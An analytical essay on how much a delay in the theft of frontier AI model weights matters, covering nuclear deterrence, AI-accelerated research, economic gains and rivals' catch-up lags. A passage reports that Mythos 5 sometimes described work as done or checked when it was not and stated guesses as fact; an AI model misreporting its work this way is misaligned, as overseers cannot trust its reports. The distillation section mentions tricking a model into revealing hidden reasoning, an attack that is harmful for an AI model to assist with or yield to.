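If a launcher leaves just after one photograph and drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 160 kilometres when the next is taken four hours later, an area of about 80,000 square kilometres. With 30 evenly spaced photographs a day, the gap is 48 minutes and the area shrinks to about 3,200 square kilometres. A model that uses data on the roads and the crews' habits could reduce it further. The attacker would probably bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area would use up less of a limited supply.

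Ordinary photographs fail at night and under cloud, so the attacker also needs radar satellites. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated constellations of them and found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the system would be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that the defender already had. Li was more guarded about an earlier American plan in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), and doubted that radar could follow Chinese launchers persistently but did not regard their survival as guaranteed.

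Decoys are one such countermeasure. Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 900 dummies, and the attacker's software recognises 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes 10 percent of the dummies for real ones. The attacker would have to hit 185 targets and would still miss five launchers. The defender can also move its launchers faster, cover roads with netting or shoot down satellites. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, though shooting down satellites might start the war the defender wants to avoid.

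Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the deceiver more than the searcher. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name, describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-made fakes with false signals and radar deception. More sensors don't necessarily help if an enemy can fake some of what they detect. Geist also argues in his book that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

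Geist's argument implies that stolen weights could help a country keep its own nuclear deterrent. If the American military had built its image-recognition system on a commercial model, a country with a copy of that model could test its decoys against a similar system until they worked. An American defender would still see the theft as a loss.

People who worry about AI's effect on deterrence can answer that a state could cause trouble without finding all of its enemy's missiles. A RAND report quoted in Government Executive (2018) warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". Expecting some of its missiles to survive a first strike reassures a state only if it believes the potential attacker expects this too.

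### Disrupting command and communications

An attacker could prevent a missile launch by stopping anyone from ordering it, without destroying the missile. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI might help an attacker locate mobile command posts, but it cannot do much about a bunker 700 metres underground, whose location may already be known.

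Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence. A model that finds flaws and builds exploits, as in the previous section, might help an attacker blind the warning system or delay an order. Even a short delay could be enough. Pimpale notes that a submarine close to the coast could fire a missile on a low path and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes, compared with roughly half an hour for a missile from another continent. If leaders needed eight minutes to confirm the attack and order a reply, a cyberattack that delayed them by three more minutes would let the first missiles land before their own left the silos, though any submarines they had at sea would survive.

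An attacker needs much more than a good model to compromise nuclear command networks. These networks are among the best protected anywhere, and some run on non-digital equipment. The attacker has to get in, stay hidden for months and know which machines matter, but can practise only on a replica and may not know enough to build an accurate one. If the defender finds the intruder, it may assume that a first strike is coming. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* says that the difficulty of gaining covert control over these networks "cannot be overstated", though it also describes a risk of confusion and organisational breakdown.

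The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) predicts that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems will make American nuclear command faster and more resilient, but also open it to new kinds of attack. Fetter and Sankaran note that large constellations of small satellites could replace the few big ones that now carry warnings and orders, so an attacker would have many more to disable.

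Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if command fails completely. A British submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker who cut communications to prevent a launch might therefore cause one.

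It is hard to judge how likely AI is to undermine nuclear deterrence, because the evidence is secret. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that too much writing on the subject rests on unfounded guesses about what cyberattacks can do and how leaders would respond. That criticism applies to reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. A government could get better evidence by giving its own testers the strongest available model and a realistic copy of its command network, then seeing what they could disrupt.

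### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few that survived. To do so, it would have to detect each launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them, all in less than half an hour. AI could help predict the warheads' paths and recognise decoys, and might help design lighter interceptors.

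Missile defense would still require building and launching a vast number of interceptors. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on an American system now called Golden Dome, part of which would orbit the Earth. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that the system would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of space-based interceptors, initially costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. These interceptors would need replacing as they fell out of orbit. Stein and colleagues also think that Russia and China could easily build effective countermeasures.

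Pimpale argues that AI could undermine deterrence by changing what it costs each side to counter the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses because it must spend ten times as much as the attacker. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating design, testing, paperwork and much else. A country with a large lead in AI could then build defences that its rival could not afford to overwhelm.

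The published costs of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American rocket companies that Pimpale cites as evidence, support only part of that tenfold saving. Research accounts for 28 to 48 percent of the companies' spending, administration for 21 or 22 percent, and manufacturing and launches for the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale thinks much of this is possible, since a navigation instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

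Even a tenfold saving may not be enough, because it would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach the $100,000 in his example. Also, only some of the interceptors in orbit are in range when a missile takes off. If one in twenty were, the defender would need twenty in orbit for each missile, plus more for decoys.

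A country that fears missile defences can avoid them by sending missiles from unexpected directions, launching many at once, or using manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. A country might even smuggle a bomb in beforehand. Each alternative has weaknesses, but an attacker would have to defeat them all to be safe from retaliation.

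### From a stolen model to a fielded weapon

Months of delay matter little if a thief has to spend years building equipment. The world launched about 2,800 satellites in 2023, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and at that pace launching 20,000 interceptors would take seven years. Launches are becoming cheaper, and a determined state could go faster, but everyone would see the satellites arriving in orbit.

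Suppose a surveillance system needs two years of design and six years of manufacture and launch, and a stolen model makes design four times as fast but doesn't speed up manufacture or launch. A country that steals the weights at the start finishes the system in six and a half years. If better security delays the theft by three months, it finishes about two months later. If it steals nothing but has an equally good model of its own after eight months, it finishes in seven years. Stealing the weights at the start therefore saves six months, and a three-month delay removes a little over a third of that saving. Meanwhile, the target country has more than six years to build decoys and make its submarines quieter.

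Software that works with existing equipment could be fielded much faster. The hardware to run a better sonar or image-search program may already be in place, and a cyberattack needs mainly skilled people and access to the network. Anthropic's prediction that a state could field a new ability within weeks is plausible for such uses. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a commander who would try a new model on a few drones next month might want years of testing before staking the country's survival on it.

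The quickest uses of AI are also the hardest to notice. Winter-Levy points out that if a state suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collects, its rivals might not know. They would keep parking their launchers in places that were no longer safe. Here a few months could matter, because most of the delay before a rival responds is the time it takes to notice the threat. Once it does, countermeasures such as moving the launchers more often may take only days.

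The theft of a model's weights might threaten a country other than the one where the model was developed. If China stole an American model and used it to search satellite images, Indian or Russian launchers could be at risk before American submarines were. Delaying the theft would then protect countries other than the United States, unless China could soon do the same with its own models.

Designing weapons with AI falls between these cases. A model might produce a better seeker, warhead decoy or guidance program in weeks, but engineers still have to test it. A design that fits an existing missile could reach the field fairly soon, but if it needs a new factory, building one may take so long that the thief loses the head start in design.

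Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If AI progressed much faster, with a model improving from below human ability to far above it within months, even a government that adapts quickly might fall behind. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect physics and institutions to slow the attacker too, because armies have to test new systems, rewrite plans and persuade leaders to trust them. Geist suspects that even very advanced AI may be unable to compute solutions to some of the problems, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

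A state may also decline to use an advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the several years before the Soviets also had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders expecting that the public would not accept a surprise nuclear attack. But a government that expected to lose its advantage within months might feel more pressure to use it than those leaders did in the 1940s.

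### Acting before the threshold

Fear of a first strike can be dangerous long before anyone could carry one out. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that winning the race to build advanced AI will not let a country rule the world if deterrence stays intact, and that rivals will take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate if AI threatens it. Pimpale likewise expects threatened rivals to build more weapons, shorten the time leaders have to decide, and prepare to launch on the first warning. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental war more likely.

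Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI into its nuclear forces in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. A country that wants its opponent to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions therefore has some interest in that opponent's weapons being able to survive a first strike.

Threatened states might attack the AI programme instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks on training or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. According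 to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the three see this strategy as the way for great powers to avoid dangerous instability, because a rival's superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

The threat works only if states can see how close their rivals are. They can count data centres and estimate how much power these use, but they can't tell from the outside how well a training run is going or what the model is for. Claude Mythos Preview improved considerably at hacking between two unreleased versions, without any new construction that a satellite could photograph. The secret improvement in intelligence analysis that worries Winter-Levy would be just as hard to detect. A rival that waits for proof may act too late, because sabotaging a training run does not erase a finished model, which can be copied to a safe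 place within hours.

Acting on weaker signs leads to false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is about to cross the threshold, and a spy agency detects 80 percent of real cases but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of other years. About 70 percent of its alarms will be false. A government that responds to each alarm with a quiet cyberattack might escape serious consequences, but one that responds with missiles would probably start a needless war.

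The objection that securing model weights encourages rivals to race is more serious if AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A rival that can't steal a model to check how capable it is might attack on suspicion, rather than only speed up its own AI development.

Lalwani recommends reviewing nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, and keeping lines of communication open between rivals. In a 2026 RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the United States to make itself resilient to whatever AI brings instead of relying on winning the race. A country that can ride out an attack has less reason to sabotage a rival's data centre in response to an uncertain warning, and anyone who steals a model gets less military use out of it.

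## Automated AI research and economic advantage as thresholds

A state that steals a model to search satellite images gets better at that task. If it uses the model for AI research instead, it can build a better model, which can help build the next one. The theft then speeds up the state's whole AI programme, and the state keeps that progress after the stolen model is out of date.

### When research doubles in speed

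In the earlier example, the thief is at 13 when the frontier is at 20, and both sides improve by one unit a month, so the thief is seven months behind. Now suppose the frontier model doubles the speed of research for whoever uses it. The table shows the best model each side can build itself, so it leaves out the stolen copy.

| Month | Leader, if its research doubles in speed | Leader, if it stays at the old speed | Thief who steals in month 0 | Thief who steals in month 3 | Thief who never steals |
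|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 26 | 23 | 19 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 34 | 27 | 27 | 24 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 23 |

If both sides double their speed, the thief stays seven units behind, but his lag in time halves to three and a half months. If only the thief doubles his speed, he draws level in month 7 and then pulls ahead.

When both sides speed up, delaying the theft by three months leaves the thief permanently ten units behind instead of seven, because he never makes up the three months of faster research he missed. In the steady-progress example, he got the same benefit three months later. If the leader doesn't speed up, the delay means the thief catches up in month 10 instead of month 7.

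A leader that built the model would normally use it too, so the second case needs an explanation. The leader might hold back for safety, as Amodei has proposed, or its security rules, which a thief would not have to follow, might limit its use of the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that OpenAI required staff to run GPT-6 Astra in more secure research environments after early evidence in August that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the week after that requirement, the computing allocated to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the difference.

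The example may overstate how well the thief does, since the leader's next model could triple the speed of research while the thief still has the one that doubles it. The thief would then fall behind by one unit a month until he built or stole a better model.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a test on a large model can occupy many chips for days. Writing the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day does not make the experiment run faster. Some AI progress also comes from bigger training runs, and better ideas do not lower the cost of powering those runs or speed up building the chips for them.

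When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that its technical staff thought the model made them about four times as productive, on average, as they would be with no AI. It estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The productivity figure came from an informal Slack poll that 130 employees chose to answer, and Anthropic later warned against relying on such quick reactions.

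Ryan Greenblatt works through the connection between the two figures in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His rough formula for the speed of research into better methods is

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing for experiments)^0.45

If the staff work four times as fast with the same chips, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the remaining third to larger training runs, which do not speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

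The exponents are guesses. The same fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3 if labour's exponent were 0.3, and by 2.1 if it were 0.7. Greenblatt also doubted that the staff were four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. His low-confidence guess was a factor of 1.55, which by his formula makes progress about 18 percent faster.

Greenblatt and Anthropic disagreed about what it would take to double the pace. Anthropic thought productivity would have to rise roughly fortyfold, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Greenblatt's formula requires a labour speed-up of only 5.3 times. Part of the disagreement may come from the survey, since a person who says "four times" after a few seconds' thought may mean only that coding, which is one part of the job, goes faster.

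### What the companies measured later in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. Most measurements since then suggest that AI is further along in engineering, though it is also moving into research.

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it depends on what those models count as leading work. The share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, though in practice Claude also helps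 with the part that people lead. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

OpenAI's September report counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday in its research organisation. In November, *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate covers only work they thought worth trying. It could stay flat while the agents improved if researchers kept giving them harder tasks.

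Results vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI had already found that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

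Planning matters a great deal if chips are the bottleneck, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. If a model's choices let a laboratory learn twice as much from each chip, the effect would be the same as doubling the chips available for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.37 times as fast, even if nobody works faster.

An internal Anthropic comparison suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. When real research sessions reached a difficult point, Claude's choice held up against the human's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

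### Whether progress itself has sped up

These measurements concern work done inside a company. The best evidence on how fast the resulting models are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

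METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the original pace. That is close to what Greenblatt calculated for a fourfold gain in labour, half a year after he doubted that Anthropic had achieved such a gain.

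The estimate has two serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The published part relies on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from Anthropic's earlier models having scored too low.

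In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the new model stood about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had, a pattern that looked like one jump followed by ordinary progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public record leaves out these models, which a thief could take, so it understates how fast his target is improving.

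In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much research labour has sped up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that for overall progress to double while training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current speedup at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

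The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's calculation is very uncertain and the staff are again estimating their own productivity. Code output gives a lower bound, but that bound is disputed. Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase in code merged by Anthropic's contributors implies at least a doubling of researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if only the 1.4 figure is right, a stolen model could now make a noticeable difference to a rival's research.

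### A slope that may contain a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI makes research twice as fast. In August, the public version of the company's risk report put the speed-up at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That figure is below the threshold, but a thief would gain almost as much from a model with that speed-up as from one that reached two.

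A sharp threshold is more likely at the point where the acceleration starts to sustain itself. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. If each generation requires 1.6 times as much work as the last, progress slows, with the second generation taking 12.8 months and the third 13.7. If each requires only 1.2 times as much work, each takes four fifths as long as the one before, and the seventh takes 3.1 months.

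A small change in either number determines which of these futures follows. An outside observer would see little at first, because the difference between 12.8 months and 9.6 could easily be due to luck in one training run. As generations get shorter, a three-month delay sets a thief back further, from a quarter of a generation at the beginning to almost a whole one by the seventh.

Nobody knows which side of that line AI research is on. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of compounding speed-ups leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the details. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and says computing may become a tighter limit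 as other bottlenecks ease. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

The shrinking human share of the work could produce a second sharp change. The earlier calculation showed that most of the gain from automation comes as the last few percent of human work disappears, and the figures of 26 and 46 percent are far from that point. They measure different things and neither shows how soon that point will come, but both have risen quickly.

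The evidence from 2026 suggests that each month of delay in the theft of model weights is worth more than the month before, but it doesn't identify any one month as decisive.

### Economic advantage

A model could also be decisive by making its holder much richer. Amodei believes AI could greatly accelerate economic growth, but a thief would not benefit from all of that growth.

Building data centres adds to a country's output while construction lasts, but a country that steals a model's weights gets none of that output. It could gain only by using the model to make its own economy more productive.

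Company profits would be a poor early sign of such a gain. If competitors all use AI to cut costs and then lower their prices, customers benefit and no company's profits rise.

If a stolen model raised a country's growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, getting it three months later would leave the economy about half a percent smaller. That is a large sum of money, but hardly enough to change the balance of power. If the model raised growth to 30 percent, the same delay would leave the economy about 6 percent smaller. Growth that fast would require running the model across much of the economy, which takes far more chips than research does. Businesses would also adopt it at different times, so the gain would probably build gradually.

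AI companies are an exception to slow adoption because their researchers can use a new model on the day it is ready and already work with its predecessor. The effect on research could therefore become large before the rest of the economy changes much, and economic statistics would provide little warning of it.

### What a thief could do without the leader's resources

A rival laboratory that stole the weights of Fable 5 could use the model for AI research that Anthropic's filters keep customers from doing with it. The filters detect attempts to speed up frontier AI development, such as building the software for a large training run or designing AI chips, and pass those requests to a weaker model. The *System Card* explains that Anthropic does not want to accelerate developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

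Running the model would probably be a small expense for a large state. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A laboratory with 200 researchers who each used that much would spend $480,000 a day, or $120 million over 250 working days.

Chips for experiments are the harder problem, especially if the thief keeps the stolen model in one secret facility. If running the model takes half the chips there, Greenblatt's exponents imply that the loss of computing for experiments cuts the speed of research to 73 percent. The model then has to make the staff about 1.76 times as fast before it helps at all. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview in April was only 1.55, so the thief would have done better to run fewer copies of it. If the model made the staff four times as fast, the thief's overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.75 times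 for a leader that has chips to spare.

In the units of the first example, that thief falls behind by 0.35 units a month, compared with 0.75 without the theft. The stolen model more than halves the rate at which he loses ground, but it doesn't let him overtake anyone. Delaying the theft by three months leaves him permanently 1.2 units further behind, which is a little under a month of progress at his speed with the stolen model.

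The thief's staff would also have to supervise the model. Anthropic looked for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model stated a guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. In one case it described a software release as healthy after looking for a single type of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. An engineer who knew the system caught the mistake. A less experienced laboratory would catch fewer such mistakes and might build several months of work on a wrong result.

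The leader's agents also work with the company's own code, notes and records of past experiments, including the failures. A thief who took only the weights would have to connect the model to his own code and repeat many of those failures. Stealing the records as well would save him that work.

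## How quickly rivals reach the same ability without stealing

A state gains nothing by stealing a model once it has built an equally good one or can download one. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. Some of the disagreement is about the actual size of the gap, but much of it comes from different ways of measuring it.

### What a lag measures

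The usual way to measure a rival's lag is to find when the leader first reached the rival's benchmark score. If a Chinese model scores 40 in September and the best American model first scored 40 in March, the lag is six months.

The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. A defender wants to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level, which depends on how fast the rival is improving. Suppose the leader scores 20 on a capability scale after gaining one point a month, and the rival scores 13. The lag is seven months, but the rival will need ten months to reach 20 if it gains 0.7 points a month and five if it gains 1.4.

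Release dates add another error, because a thief can take a model as soon as training ends. If the leader keeps a finished model for three months before releasing it and the rival keeps its own for one, a five-month gap between releases means a seven-month gap between finished models. If the rival holds its model back longer than the leader does, the gap between releases overstates the real lag. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thought it quite possible that Chinese developers had very good models they had not shown anyone.

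### One model with three lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it only five months behind. On AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best hacking model even then.

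Developers' own figures tend to be kinder. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. A developer may have trained its model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, or tuned it to similar ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. (Z.ai is the name Zhipu AI uses outside China.)

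| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Repairing reported software faults (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on the private programming test, although it appears to have caught up on the science questions. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Tuning to public tests may not fully explain why the model did better on science than on programming, since the exploit test is also public and shows an equally wide gap, and the science questions are now too easy to distinguish the models.

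A capability index avoids depending on one test, but averaging can hide the skill a defender cares about. Its breadth also depends on the data available. AISI and CAISI, for example, placed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a combined scale of hacking ability using results from just one benchmark.

Government testers have some advantages over other testers. They can write secret tasks, run every model in the same way, and get American developers to switch off the safeguards that make their models refuse. But AISI did not adjust its software to get the most out of the open-weight models, which an intelligence service would do, and thinks it probably underrated them slightly.

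### The reception of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within days, Axios reported that it could match Opus 4.8 as an agent. Earlier that month, David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, had said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. By the end of June, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that security researchers thought GLM-5.2 equalled Anthropic's Mythos model at some kinds of bug-finding.

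In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February. That makes it six months behind overall and four in hacking. AISI also measured a lag of four months on short hacking tasks, but nearly seven on simulated networks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

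GLM-5.2 was weaker at building exploits than at finding bugs, so the researchers who praised its bug-finding may still have been right. A headline about a rival having "caught up in cybersecurity" is therefore of little use to a defender unless it specifies the skill.

### Catching up with Mythos Preview

These figures all describe the lag during an average stretch of progress, but the argument for delay depends most on how long rivals take to catch up after a model crosses a threshold. Mythos Preview's exploit-building is the best example so far, and ExploitBench, the exploit test in the table above, gives a fairly clear starting point for measuring that lag. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. A model receives the flawed program and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The top grade is for arbitrary code execution, which lets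 the attacker run any code on the target.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the top grade on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model in that comparison reached it, though one model elsewhere had reached it on two flaws with special software.

In July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It looked close to the frontier on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, it never reached the top grade, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. It did better against the simulated company network, averaging 17 of the 32 steps and completing the attack in one of ten attempts.

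GLM-5.3 then closed the gap within weeks. In the comparison described earlier, its success rate was so close to that of Mythos Preview that the difference could be chance. Zhipu AI had published the model's weights by early September, so the catch-up time for exploit-building was about five months from the Mythos Preview announcement.

GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview at everything. On Epoch's index of hacking skills, it scored level with the best closed models of six to seven months before its release, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That means early March at the latest, before Mythos Preview was announced. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).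 That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

Open-weight models probably caught up on network attacks in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's model from October with Anthropic's from June on three simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. The two models performed about equally, though neither could complete the hardest network. Mythos 5 was somewhat better than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight developer had probably matched Mythos Preview at network attacks too, six or seven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

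| Rival model | Skill | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits, compared with Mythos Preview | Fasano and colleagues | About 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Network attacks, compared with Mythos 5 | AISI | About 4, or 5 to the release of the weights |

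The lag after Mythos Preview was about the same as the general lag. It was probably also shorter than Anthropic had expected, since SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the company had predicted that many other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months. This is a single case, and rivals might take longer to reach a threshold that depended more on chips.

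A state that stole Mythos Preview in early May would have had about four months before it could download an equally good exploit builder. If better security had delayed the theft until early August, the state would have had about one month. The delay would have removed three quarters of the head start, which supports the view that a few months matter near a threshold. But a theft in September would have added almost nothing to the state's ability to build exploits, as the steady-progress argument implies.

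AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. But a constant gap in months can still mean a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a leader five months ahead could finish tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival could. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead lets it finish tasks 2.6 times as long.

### How distillation shortens the lag

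Distillation is one reason rivals catch up so quickly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes uses that go beyond training on a better model's answers. A developer can trick the better model into revealing its hidden step-by-step reasoning, which is often more useful to copy than the answer. The developer can also have the better model clean errors out of training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, such as converting a large program to another programming language.

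American companies disclosed several distillation campaigns in 2026, and in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling on an industrial scale. Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The campaigns ran through networks of fraudulent accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and closed accounts were replaced immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

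Nathan Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of that total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for its R1 model. A third is actually between 8 and 21 times as large, which is still a lot of high-quality training data, especially for companies short of chips.

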